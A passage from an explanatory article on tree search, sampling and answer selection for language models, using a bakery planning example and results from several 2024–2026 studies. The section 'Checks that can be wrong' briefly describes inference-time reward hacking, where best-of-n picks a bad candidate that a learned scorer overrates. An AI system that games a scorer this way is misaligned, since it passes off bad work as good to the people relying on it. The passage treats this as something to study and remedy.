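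Picking a branch to expand involves a trade-off between branches that look good and branches the program has hardly explored. Tang, Chen and Lan (2026), in *Agent Alpha*, which describes a system that operates desktop software, give the standard rule. The program picks the branch with the highest

Q + c × √(ln N / n)

where Q is the average value found below the branch, n is the number of visits to it, N is the number of visits to its parent, and c sets the weight on exploring. Suppose N is 10 and c is 0.5. A branch with a value of 0.6 after eight visits gets 0.87, and one with a value of 0.5 after two visits gets 1.04, so the program explores the second. Searches that follow this rule belong to the family called Monte Carlo tree search, which is also behind the strongest Go programs.

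Tree of Thoughts brought tree search to language models in 2023, using a sentence or short passage of reasoning as each step. Later that year, Language Agent Tree Search applied Monte Carlo tree search to agents that act in an environment and get feedback from it. Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024) point out in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* that early successes came mostly from somewhat contrived problems such as the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers to make 24. The possible steps in such a game are obvious, but the bakery's owner has to think of her own options.

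### Three branches, one plan

The program chooses which branches to explore, but the model generates all of them. Sharon notes that a program can't try every possible step, because the number of possible steps grows exponentially with step length. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different texts of 20 tokens. The program considers only the handful of steps that the model proposes, so those proposals determine which part of the space it explores.

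A search for the bakery might begin like this:

| First step | Judge's score | Steps proposed next |
|---|---|---|
| Call an emergency repair service | 0.6 | Ring the manufacturer, or ring a local electrician |
| Get a technician in before nine | 0.6 | Ring a local electrician, or offer to pay double |
| Have the oven fixed this morning | 0.5 | Look for a spare heating element, or ring the manufacturer |

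All nine branches of the tree involve repairing the oven. More searching may find a better way to repair it. The school kitchen can still appear lower in the tree, for example as a fallback if every technician is busy, but the model writes each lower step with "repair the oven" already in its context.

With the probabilities from the earlier example, three independent proposals from the trained model are all repairs more than a third of the time. A program can prevent this by discarding duplicates and asking again until it has three different options.

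| Chance that the school kitchen is one of three branches | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Independent proposals | 14% | 0.4% |
| Duplicates replaced | 22% | 1.6% |

Replacing duplicates makes the kitchen about four times as likely to appear after training, but the refund and subcontracting usually take the free places.

In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) measured how varied a tree's branches are. For each creative-writing prompt, they collected eight responses and counted how many were functionally different. Their trees had only one level, so the counts reflect the branching and not the search that would follow.

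| Distinct responses out of eight | Temperature 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, no tree | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Tree of Thoughts, with a list of approaches in the prompt | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| A different approach imposed on each branch | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.9 |

Ordinary Tree of Thoughts branches were slightly less varied than plain samples. In the last row, the system chose a personality trait and a target age group for each branch and wrote the opening words, so the model had to continue in that direction. A judge model also gave these responses higher quality scores. Showing the model the same approaches without imposing them helped much less.

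However, somebody had to write the list of approaches. Personality traits and age groups suit stories, but they would not help much with a broken oven. A list that included "use equipment belonging to someone else" would probably lead to the school kitchen, but whoever wrote it would already have done much of the thinking.

### Discarding duplicates and repeated actions

To avoid duplicates, Agent Alpha asks for actions one at a time and accepts an action only if it still differs from its siblings after a program removes superficial differences. For example, clicks at the screen positions (300, 450) and (300, 452) press the same button, so only one becomes a branch. When few distinct actions are available, the tree has fewer branches at that point.

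On OSWorld, a set of tasks in real desktop applications, Agent Alpha completed 64.27% of the tasks with GPT-5-mini. Agent S3, which makes three complete attempts and picks the best, completed 54.29% with the same model. But successful tasks took Agent Alpha 1,117 seconds on average, about 3.6 times as long as Agent S3's 313 seconds, so the higher score could come from the tree search, the extra running time, or both. With GPT-5.2, Agent Alpha completed 77.29% of the tasks.

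How Agent Alpha passes values up the tree strongly affects its success. It keeps the highest value below a branch, whereas the standard method averages them. Suppose "find another oven" leads to three plans scored 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, and "repair the oven" leads to three plans each scored 0.5. The repair has the higher average (0.50 against 0.37), but finding another oven has the higher maximum (0.9 against 0.5). When Tang and colleagues switched to averaging, success fell to 45.42%, below Agent S3's rate. Scoring siblings separately instead of side by side also lowered success, to 57.96%. The risk of keeping the maximum is that one inflated score can make a bad branch look good.

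The researchers did not report results with duplicate removal switched off, so its contribution is unknown. Success rose as the limit on siblings increased from one to five, then levelled off. The researchers infer that the best action is usually among the model's five most probable, but success would also level off if most further proposals were duplicates, which the program discards.

Duplicates are also easier to detect among clicks than among plans. "Call a technician" and "get someone in to fix the oven" share no words, so a program that compares wording would keep both. It would need a model to judge whether they propose the same thing.

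An agent can also repeat itself over time, by trying the same locked door again and again. Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *DORA Explorer*, tackle both kinds of repetition in text games, without building a tree. At each turn, the model decides whether to take its most probable action or explore. If it explores, it lists 20 possible actions in one reply, and a program removes those already tried in the same situation. The program scores the rest:

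score = 0.8 × mean − 0.2 × variance

The program computes the mean and variance of the log probabilities of the action's tokens and rescales each to run from 0 to 1 across the candidates. It then draws an action with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). The model sets λ, typically to 2.5, which makes the highest-scoring action at most about 12 times as likely to be drawn as the lowest-scoring one.

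The table gives average scores, as percentages of the maximum, for Qwen2.5 7B in two of the five game collections.

| Method | TextWorld (cooking) | ScienceWorld (science tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct choice of action | 29.2 | 13.5 |
| Tree of Thoughts prompt | 11.4 | 10.1 |
| List of actions, random choice | 15.3 | 11.5 |
| DORA Explorer | 45.4 | 19.0 |

The third row is the most informative because it uses the same procedure for listing actions and the same choice of when to explore. A varied list made the agent perform worse when it picked from the list at random. The Tree of Thoughts entry is a tree in a limited sense, since the model writes three actions, scores them and picks one in a single reply, and no program returns to an earlier game state.

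Much of DORA Explorer's gain probably comes from avoiding and escaping loops. In TextWorld with Llama 3.1 8B, Gurjar and colleagues counted 185 loops for DORA Explorer and more than 600 for every other method. The agent escaped from 19.5% of its loops with DORA Explorer and at most 3.6% with the other methods. They didn't test a version that kept the scoring but drew the candidates independently, so it isn't clear how much the joint list contributed. Their score also favours actions to which the model already assigns a high probability. If the bakery's list included the school kitchen, this method would usually rank it below the repair, at least until the owner had tried the repair and failed.

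### Searching over observations

*Planning In Natural Language* moves the search to an earlier stage. Its method, PlanSearch, asks what is true of a problem before asking what to do about it. For a programming problem, it works like this:

1. The model makes three to six observations about the problem.
2. A program forms every combination of up to two observations, including none. Four observations give 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 combinations.
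3. The model derives further observations from each combination, and the program combines those in the same way.
4. For each final combination, the model describes a solution in words. It then criticises that solution as if it were wrong and describes another.
5. The model turns each description into pseudocode, then into a Python program.

This usually produces 300 to 400 programs. Many of the observations may be false, but they are meant to give the model different starting points. In the bakery example, one observation might be that the staff and ingredients are fine and only the oven is missing, and another that the school doesn't cook at weekends. A model given both is much more likely to suggest the school's kitchen than one given only "the oven is broken".

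Wang and colleagues tested the method on recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming tasks. The middle column shows a simpler version, in which the model describes one idea and then writes code for it.

| Solved within 200 programs | Plain sampling | Idea first | PlanSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.6% | 70.2% | 77.0% |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 70.4% | 73.0% |
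| GPT-4o mini | 53.3% | 59.4% | 64.9% |
| o1-mini | 90.8% | 91.2% | 91.3% |

The paper's headline comparison is between Claude with PlanSearch, at 77.0%, and GPT-4o with plain sampling, at 60.6%. When both methods used the same model, PlanSearch beat plain sampling by 21.4 percentage points for Claude and 12.4 for GPT-4o. More than two-thirds of each gain came from describing an idea first, and the rest came from combining observations. PlanSearch barely helped o1-mini, an early reasoning model that already solved most of the problems.

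Two further experiments suggest that the idea matters more than the code. GPT-4o mini solved many more problems when it received a description of a correct solution, even one only about ten tokens long. In the second experiment, it wrote five ideas for each of 75 problems and 25 programs for each idea. Most ideas led either to almost no correct programs or to almost all correct ones, so writing more programs from a bad idea would rarely have helped.

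Across models and methods, coverage rose more between one program and 200 when a judge model rated the ideas as more varied. Part of this correlation may come from how the gain is measured. Spreading attempts over more ideas tends to lower accuracy on the first program, which makes any later improvement look larger. PlanSearch did reduce first-attempt accuracy for several models, including Claude.

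PlanSearch also used about 1,400 tokens per program, compared with 244 for plain sampling, and became the better choice only at budgets above roughly 10,000 tokens per problem. Programming suits it because a computer can test hundreds of candidates, whereas the bakery's owner has no such test for 300 plans. PlanSearch reached 77.1% within 20 submissions after discarding programs that failed the sample tests supplied with each problem.

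### A tree in name only

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, found that a gain credited to tree search came from the prompt. They used DisasterBench, where a model plans how to combine 26 tools, such as flood mapping and damage assessment, for a disaster response. The benchmark scores a plan without running it, counting it as correct if it exactly matches a reference that experts have checked.

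The researchers took existing tree-search code and switched off four of its five ways of proposing steps. Each request then produced a complete plan that didn't depend on any earlier plan. The program was effectively drawing independent samples, but with a different prompt from the ordinary sampling baseline. To isolate the prompt's effect, they also drew independent samples with the tree's prompt.

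The table gives results for GPT-4o mini on 183 tasks. Every method used about 240,000 tokens per task.

| Method | Tasks with a correct plan found | Tasks with a correct plan returned | Distinct valid plans per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling, ordinary prompt | 139 | 121 | 2.3 |
| Nominal tree search | 153 | 131 | 4.2 |
| Independent sampling, tree's prompt | 154 | 129 | 4.1 |
| Search with all five ways of proposing steps | 146 | 123 | 4.8 |

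Nominal tree search found a correct plan on 14 more tasks than ordinary sampling, and the tree's prompt alone reproduced that gain. It also nearly doubled the number of distinct plans. With Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, independent samples with the tree's prompt found correct plans for 160 tasks, compared with 162 and 157 in two runs of nominal tree search.

The method in the last row does adapt, because later steps can build on earlier ones. It was not significantly better than ordinary sampling with GPT-4o mini, and it was worse with Qwen. In the Qwen tests, it found correct plans for 147 tasks in both runs, while ordinary sampling found them for 159 and 162. A wider version used 54% more tokens and found correct plans for only three more tasks.

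In a pilot with 40 tasks, Chen and colleagues also tried a search that used scores to choose which branches to expand. It found correct plans for 35 tasks, the same number as independent sampling, while choosing branches at random found them for 37. These differences are too small to rank the methods. The scores may not have helped because the program often returned to finished plans that already had good scores. In the logs, about a third of score-guided rounds reached nothing new, compared with a quarter under random choice.

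In Chen and colleagues' tasks, no tool ran and no result came back, so adaptive tree search was guided only by scores of how good a plan looked on paper. They don't claim that the method is ineffective in general.

### Correct plans lost at selection

In each of 11 sets of results, covering both models and all the methods, the system found a correct plan but returned a wrong one on 18 to 34 tasks. A check for formatting errors and impossible connections between tools never removed the last correct plan. These errors came from the final step, a plurality vote, which returned a wrong plan in 289 cases where a correct one was available. The wrong plan had more votes in 265 of these cases and won a tie in the other 24.

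The researchers checked whether the exact-match rule was too strict. Of 60 outvoted cases they examined, 57 had real errors: 35 used a wrong tool and 22 passed the wrong information between tools. The other three only changed the order of independent steps. In one task, two tools should both have received the same satellite image, but 25 of 32 ordinary samples fed the first tool's output into the second. The tree's better prompt turned the correct answer from a minority into the majority, with 29 of 32 samples correct.

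More samples continued to uncover correct plans after they had stopped improving the final choice. With GPT-4o mini, nominal tree search returned 131 correct plans at both eight and 32 samples per task, while the number of tasks with a correct plan somewhere in the set rose from 143 to 153.

A verifier can recover some of these plans, but it may overturn even more correct choices. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o as the verifier and showed it the three plans with the most votes and the tool specifications, but not the vote counts. In 181 cases where the vote was wrong and a correct plan was among the three, it chose correctly 90 times, compared with about 66 expected from random picks. But a real system doesn't know in advance which votes are wrong, and when the verifier decided every contested case in the nine main sets, it fixed the same 90 errors and overturned 175 correct choices.

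Letting the verifier overrule only close votes avoided most of the damage but brought no reliable gain. The best cutoff gained four cases, but the gain disappeared when the researchers chose the cutoff on some runs and tested it on others. GPT-4o is an old model, and a stronger verifier might do better.

### When a tree adds something

Feedback partway through a plan can make tree search far more efficient than sampling whole plans. Suppose a plan has four steps and the model gets each one right half the time, so one plan in 16 succeeds. If the program can check only finished plans, it needs 16 attempts on average, or 64 steps. If it can check each step and undo a wrong one, it needs an average of two tries per step, or eight in all.

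If the right first step appears in only 0.14% of proposals, as the school kitchen does after training, tree search needs about 716 steps on average, of which 710 are attempts at the first one. That is still far fewer than the roughly 23,000 steps needed when sampling whole plans. A prompt that made the model ten times as likely to propose the kitchen would cut the tree search total to 77 steps.

Backtracking also requires a way to restore an earlier state. A program can do this for a game or a virtual desktop, though not always perfectly, and errors in rebuilding earlier states are among the main causes of Agent Alpha's remaining failures. The bakery's owner can't take back a refund once the couple have accepted it. She can search a tree of imagined steps, but its scores are only as accurate as the model's guesses about technicians and school caretakers.

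Some real steps take little effort and are easy to reverse. The owner could phone the school to ask whether its kitchen is free, and if it isn't, she could still call the repair service. A search that included such calls would get real feedback, provided the model proposed phoning the school rather than three different technicians.

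## Whether a wider set changes the final choice

Premise 5 is that selection picks the better options once they are in the set. When nobody can check the options, the usual rule is a plurality vote. Suppose the bakery's owner samples plans from the base model and picks the most common one, breaking ties at random.

| Draws | Kitchen appears at least once | Vote returns the kitchen | Vote returns the repair |
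|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 40% |
| 3 | 14% | 3.9% | 45% |
| 8 | 34% | 0.8% | 59% |
| 100 | 99.4% | practically 0 | 97% |

A hundred draws almost certainly include the school kitchen, but the vote almost certainly selects the repair. A single draw would have given the owner a better chance of getting the kitchen, at one in 20. If the repair were the best plan, though, the vote would have raised her chance of getting it from 40% to 97%.

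### Coverage rises and the vote settles

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) was an early large-scale measurement of the gap between generating a correct answer and choosing it. The study drew 10,000 answers from Llama 3 8B to each of 128 competition mathematics problems. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, rose from 82.9% with 100 answers per problem to 98.44% with all 10,000. The study tested three ways to choose a final answer: a plurality vote, the highest score from a reward model (a model trained to rate answers), and a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

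The researchers read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to easier school problems and found it sound in 96 cases, so the correct answers were mostly not lucky guesses. A good enough selector could therefore have used the reasoning to help identify correct answers.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, explain why coverage keeps rising after majority-vote accuracy levels off. With enough samples, the share giving each answer approaches the model's probability for that answer, so the vote converges on the model's most common answer. Accuracy on a benchmark then approaches the share of problems on which the most common answer is right, which they call the modal ceiling. Coverage can rise past this ceiling, towards the share of problems that the model can solve at all.

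Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, generated 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, reached 88%, while the accuracy of voting for the most common answer levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples. The model answered only 20% of the problems correctly more than half the time. So more than half of the vote's successes came from problems that the model usually got wrong, where its errors were scattered over many different answers and the correct answer was still the most common.

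When a model's most common answer is wrong, taking a majority vote over more samples makes the final choice less accurate. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the vote is right 40% of the time with one sample, 35% with three and 32% with five, and it approaches zero as more samples are added. On a whole benchmark, gains on other problems can hide these losses, and the curves that Bay and Yearick measured flattened instead of falling. In the TruthfulQA tests by Karouzos and colleagues, voting lowered overall accuracy.

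They advise stopping sampling for a vote at roughly the effective number of answers, or one divided by the sum of the squared probabilities. In their data, this is a few dozen samples at most. The rule is rough because how quickly the vote converges also depends on how far the most common answer is ahead of the next. For the bakery, the formula gives 3.6, but a vote over eight samples picks the repair only 59% of the time.

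Bay and Yearick also predict that spreading a model's answers more widely will raise the ceiling, but they leave testing this to later work. A higher temperature seems unlikely to raise the ceiling for the bakery, since in the five-option example it shrinks the repair's lead without changing the order of the options. A different prompt can change which answer is most common, as the tree's prompt did in the disaster-planning tests.

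The same gap appears when a model has to act. In *ScaleDiag*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked models where to click on a screenshot to follow an instruction. The share of items with at least one correct click in eight samples was 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points higher than the share that a single greedy answer got right. Choosing the click closest to all the others changed accuracy by −1.4 to +0.3 points. When the greedy answer was wrong but some samples were right, the correct click often appeared only once or twice in eight, so a rule based on agreement did not select it.

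### What the effective number of samples measures

Bay and Yearick give a second formula that is easy to mistake for a limit on searching for options:

effective number of samples = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of attempts at each problem, and ρ is the correlation between two attempts at the same problem, with each attempt scored as right or wrong. As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ. Survey researchers use the same correction because four people from one household tell a pollster less about a country than four from different households.

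On a benchmark, ρ is high because problems differ in difficulty. If one attempt is right, the problem is probably easy, so the next attempt will probably be right too. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, ρ was 0.47, so 10,000 attempts per problem were worth about 2.1 independent ones for estimating the model's accuracy. Adding problems would improve the estimate more than adding attempts.

Separate attempts at the same problem are nearly independent. Bay and Yearick estimated the remaining correlation at 0.0007. So the formula doesn't imply that a third sample is worthless to someone looking for a rare option.

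The formula doesn't describe selection either. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time on each of two problems. On the first, its errors are all the same wrong answer, and on the second, they are spread over 60 wrong answers with a 1% chance each. The formula treats the problems identically because it ignores which wrong answers occur, but a vote over many samples fails on the first and succeeds on the second. The paper's abstract presents the effective number as a general cutoff for sampling, which is broader than the derivation supports.

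### Predicting one person's position

In Zhao and colleagues' study of Hacker News users, verbalized sampling more than doubled coverage without raising accuracy. The models made 781 predictions from a user's past comments and a list of the positions people took in a new discussion. The consensus method in the table draws four answers, then asks the model which one best reflects their agreement. Verbalized sampling also produces four answers and takes the one with the highest stated probability.

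| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Coverage | Correct choice when covered | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 27.5% | 100% | 27.5% |
| Consensus of four samples | 33.8% | 81% | 27.3% |
| Verbalized sampling | 73.2% | 34.8% | 25.5% |

Final accuracy is the product of the other two columns, so verbalized sampling would have had to choose correctly in 37.6% of covered cases to match the direct answer's accuracy.

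Its coverage is also less impressive than it looks, because the prompt already listed every position, about six per discussion. Four different guesses made at random would include the true one about two-thirds of the time. Picking at random from four answers would be right 25% of the time, not far below 34.8%. The method mostly spread its guesses over a list it had been given, so the study is a good test of selection but not of whether a prompt can recover an option the model had missed.

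The other two models did worse with verbalized sampling than with a direct answer, by 2.7 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6.3 points for Qwen3-8B. More elaborate selection hardly helped. With 16 candidates from Qwen3-8B, a verifier trained for the task scored slightly below a plurality vote on a measure that weights all positions equally. Zhao and colleagues got their best result for that model by scoring every listed position and separately checking each one against the user's old comments. This method reached 28.0% accuracy, compared with 26.9% for direct answers, but the difference is too small to be conclusive.

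### Comparing candidates in pairs

Selection works much better on software tasks. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, had GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, attempt 500 real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified. The model wrote eight patches for each bug, and the same model then chose one without seeing the tests that decide whether a patch is correct:

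1. In several separate calls, the model judges whether each patch fixes the bug. A program drops any patch that gets no yes.
2. The model compares the surviving patches two at a time, in both orders. A patch wins a comparison only if it comes out ahead in both orders, which removes the advantage of being listed first.
3. The program returns the patch with the most wins.

A single attempt fixed 67.0% of the bugs. The patch selected from eight candidates fixed 76.4%, and at least one of the eight was correct for 79.0%. The selector recovered 78% of the possible gain over the single attempt, or about 75% if the baseline is the average of the eight patches (68.4%). Even one comparison per pair of patches raised the fix rate to 75.5%, and it added about seven cents to a cost of 90 cents per task.

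With selection this good, option generation became the main limit. For 89% of the bugs the system still failed to fix, none of the eight patches was correct. Doubling the number of patches to 16 raised coverage by only 0.2 points.

Comparing answers in pairs also worked better than judging each answer alone. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers on GSM-Plus, a set of altered school math problems.

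| Answers per problem | Coverage | Plurality vote | Judging each answer alone | Comparing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63.6 | 49.6 | 57.0 | 60.2 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 59.7 | 61.2 | 69.7 |
| 8 | 83.6 | 66.9 | 62.8 | 75.5 |

When the judge rated eight answers one by one, two or more tied for the top score on 93% of problems, so the ratings usually didn't identify a single best answer. Comparing answers in pairs recovered 77–80% of the possible gain at every size. However, the judge was from a newer generation than the model that wrote the answers, and it may simply have been better at the problems.

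Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that a weak judge can still be useful. If it prefers the better of two candidates with probability 1/2 + σ and its repeated verdicts are independent, the chance that a majority of r verdicts is wrong is at most exp(−2rσ²). For example, if a judge is right 60% of the time, the majority of 15 verdicts is right about 79% of the time. But σ has to be positive for every pair. If the judge usually prefers the worse candidate, repetition makes the error more likely, for the same reason that a plurality vote converges on a common mistake. In the bug-fixing tests, three verdicts per pair did slightly better than one, and 15 did no better than three.

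Giving the judge more information can improve the final choice even when collecting more verdicts doesn't. With the same set of candidate patches from Qwen3.6-27B, giving the judge access to the rest of the program's code raised the share of bugs fixed from 67.0% to 69.6%.

Results also varied with the model that wrote the patches. Measured against the average-patch baseline, a simpler version of the selector recovered 69% of the possible gain for GPT-5.4 nano, 58% and 46% for two Qwen models, and 27% for Gemma 4 31B. For Gemma, always taking the shortest patch worked better than using the judge.

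### Overruling the vote

A system can also keep the plurality vote and replace its answer only when other evidence is strong. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested this on 150 competition mathematics questions with three open reasoning models. The vote over 16 answers was right 78.4% of the time, and the right answer was among the 16 in 87.7% of cases. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was present 43% of the time (confidence interval 32–56%). In the other 57% of wrong votes, no method that only chose among the existing answers could have found the right one.

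The researchers therefore obtained eight further answers and overruled the vote only if enough of them agreed on a different one. They counted rescues, which replace a wrong answer with a right one, and regressions, which do the reverse:

change in accuracy = (rescues − regressions) ÷ number of cases

The table gives this change in percentage points.

| Source of the eight further answers | At least 5 agree | At least 6 agree | All 8 agree |
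|---|---|---|---|
| The same model, reasoning again | +0.7 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Programs written by the same model | +2.1 | +2.6 | +1.7 |
| A more accurate model | +8.6 | +5.0 | +0.3 |
| A less accurate model | −1.2 | −0.7 | +0.5 |

More answers from the same model rarely changed the final choice. When the original vote was wrong, the extra answers usually differed from one another or repeated the wrong answer. Programs did better, perhaps because running a program computes something the model might get wrong on its own. In a small check with one of the models, executing programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points, though that gain came from only five questions. Asking the model to predict the same programs' output led to no changes.

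Overall accuracy doesn't show how many correct answers an intervention replaces with wrong ones. For programs, requiring six matching answers instead of five reduced rescues only slightly, from 2.81 to 2.59 per 100 cases, and cut regressions from 0.67 to zero. Stricter rules mostly make overrides rarer and aren't always more reliable. With unanimity, the programs overrode the vote on only eight distinct questions.

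The large gain from adding a more accurate model is more simply explained by that model's own accuracy than by good selection. When Qwen3-30B supplied the further answers, the weakest model's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 83.6%. But a plain vote over the same eight Qwen3-30B answers alone reached 84.0%, so including the weakest model's 16 answers did not improve accuracy.

### Checks that can be wrong

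A proof checker is the best kind of verifier because it accepts a proof only if every step follows. But a valid proof may not answer the original question if someone translated that question into the wrong formal statement. Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested a model judge on hard formal mathematics problems. The judge chose among five candidate proofs without running the proof checker Lean, which raised the success rate from 19.5% to 25.0%. Running Lean on all five would have found a valid proof for 32.3% of the problems.

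Tests of computer programs are less complete. Brown and colleagues raised the share of bugs fixed on SWE-bench Lite from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. However, they used the benchmark's own scoring tests to recognise success, and a programmer with a new bug may have no such tests. For 11.3% of the bugs, the tests also gave inconsistent results on the same patch, and sometimes they rejected the official solution. In a set of 122 programming contest problems, the tests for 35 rejected some solutions known to be correct.

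Extra samples can make up for good candidates that a check wrongly rejects. Accepting bad candidates is a more serious problem when the good option is rare. Suppose a check accepts every plan to use the school kitchen and wrongly accepts 1% of all other plans. With the base model, about 84% of the plans that pass use the kitchen. After training cuts the chance of generating a kitchen plan to 0.14%, only about 12% do. Drawing more samples doesn't change these shares, because it increases good and bad passes in the same proportion.

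Learned scorers have a further weakness when a system always picks the highest-scoring candidate, as best-of-n does. With more candidates, it becomes more likely that one has a score far above its merit. *Large Language Monkeys* found only a plateau in performance, but *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that such errors do mislead best-of-n when n is large. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system chooses a bad candidate that scores well.

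Suppose the scorer always rates the kitchen above ordinary plans, but 1% of the base model's plans are bad ones that the scorer rates even higher.

| Draws | Kitchen is among the plans | Best-of-n returns the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 8 | 34% | 31% |
| 35 | 83% | 59% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 36% |
| 300 | practically 100% | 5% |

Best-of-n is most successful at around 35 draws. At 300 draws, it does no better than taking the first plan, because the draws almost certainly include an overrated plan.

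One remedy, soft best-of-n, picks a candidate at random but favours those with high scores, so a single inflated score doesn't determine the choice. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it with 75 candidate actions for models that control robots. Soft best-of-n improved results modestly, and no single setting was best for both safety and task success. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead proposes treating the scores more pessimistically, without retraining the scorer.

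Model judges can have task-specific biases. Sunkaraneni and colleagues found that their committee of judges lowered success from 80.5% to 73.0% on CommonGen, where the model must write a sentence containing a given set of words. The judges' preferences evidently didn't match the requirement to include every word, which a few lines of code can check. On Blocksworld, a set of block-stacking puzzles, the judges raised success from 59.5% to 99.0%, but a simple plan checker did equally well with about a sixth of the tokens.

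### When widening the set helps, does nothing or harms

The effect of a wider set depends on how good the model's answers already are. If q is the share of tasks on which the current answer is right, then

net change = (1 − q) × g × s − q × d

where g is the share of the remaining tasks on which the wider set contains a right option, s is the chance that the selector then picks it, and d is the share of right answers that the selector abandons.

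With the figures from Ma and Zhang (q = 78.4%, g = 43%), a selector that finds the right option half the time would raise accuracy by at most 4.6 points. That gain disappears if the selector abandons about 6% of the answers that were already right. If the model had been right on only 30% of tasks, the same selector could have added 15 points and would have done net harm only by abandoning more than half of the right answers. Widening is therefore safest where the model is usually wrong, and a strong model needs a selector that abandons fewer right answers.

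Widening the set has no effect when the new options are rewordings or are all bad, because g is then zero. Adding a rare option has almost no effect when the selector is a plurality vote, because s is then close to zero. Widening does harm when the selector loses more right answers than it gains, as GPT-4o did when it settled every contested vote in the disaster-planning tests.

The clearest gains come from selectors that use information the first answer didn't, such as the result of running a program or a direct comparison with another patch. Such information is harder to get for everyday decisions. On SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations, the committee of judges that Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested raised accuracy only from 82.5% to 83.5%. On AlphaNLI, where the model chooses the likelier explanation of events in a short story, the gain was 0.1 percentage points. Both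 sets of questions also supply the possible answers. Selection would be harder in the bakery example, because the selector would have to choose a plan that the trained model produces about once in 700 draws over a repair that it produces most of the time.

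## Whether longer reasoning brings in alternatives

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. A single run could therefore do the work of several samples and a selector, if the model thought of the school kitchen somewhere along the way. Whether it does depends on what the reasoning contains:

- Checking: the model settles on the repair, then works out whether a technician could come before nine.
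- Replacing: the model settles on the repair, realises that no technician works on Saturdays, and switches to subcontracting.
- Comparing: the model writes down the repair, the other bakery and the school kitchen, and weighs them before settling on any.

Checking a plan adds no options, while replacing it adds one at a time and only when the current plan fails. A model that replaces only failed plans therefore never considers the kitchen option if its first plan is adequate. The bakery's owner needs the model to compare options, but researchers often count checking, replacing and comparing together. Under the labelling instructions in *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), for example, both verifying a result and comparing approaches count as "reflection".

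### After the first answer

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured what models do once they have an answer. The researchers collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models (7 to 685 billion parameters) on five sets of mathematics problems. A separate language model read each solution and marked every line that stated a candidate answer. Human reviewers checked 426 of these marks and judged 94% correct. The researchers then compared each candidate with the one before it.

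Over 90% of the stretches of reasoning between one candidate answer and the next did not change the answer, and in most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer took up 17–48% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

A model should confirm an answer that is right, so the 90% figure alone doesn't show a fault. When a program stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, accuracy was 80.9%, so a perfect reviser would have confirmed about four in five of those answers and changed the rest. When the model was left to finish, accuracy rose to 84.7%, which closed about a fifth of the gap to perfect accuracy.

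Training two small models on examples of successful correction didn't make them more likely to correct a wrong answer. The chance that a right candidate answer followed a wrong one stayed at about 4–6%, whether all or none of the training examples included such a correction. Training on solutions with more reflection raised accuracy by about 4 points, but nearly all of the gain came from better first answers.

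Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) reached a harsher conclusion in *FoE*, which compared first and later solutions by five models on AIME 2025 and a set of hard science questions. Excluding cases where both were right, later solutions corrected a wrong first one in 0.9–7.1% of cases and replaced a right one with a wrong one in 13–21%. By these figures, later solutions corrected only about 1–8% of wrong first solutions.

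The two studies' results differ even for the same model on the same contest. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, Kang and colleagues found that stopping at the first answer lowered the score by 5.8 points, but in *FoE* later solutions made right answers wrong nearly three times as often as they corrected wrong ones. One possible reason is that *FoE* scores the later solutions themselves, and a model can write a wrong second solution and still submit its first. In both studies, later text seldom corrected a wrong answer.

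*FoE* also suggests that correction works better during a model's first solution than in later ones. The researchers told Qwen3-8B that it had made an error early in its reasoning. The model fixed the error 67% of the time while it was still writing its first solution. In later solutions, it mostly changed the wording and kept the faulty logic, or refused to change anything.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of approach instead of changes of answer. GPT-4o labelled over a million pieces of reasoning on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles, and found a change of approach in 6.3%. In mathematics, a small Qwen model was right 14% of the time when it changed approach and 33% when it didn't. Much of this gap arises because hard problems prompt more changes. Comparing attempts at the same problem reduces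 it to about 8 points, and even that doesn't prove that changing course did the damage, since a model may change course because the attempt is already going badly.

### Before the first answer

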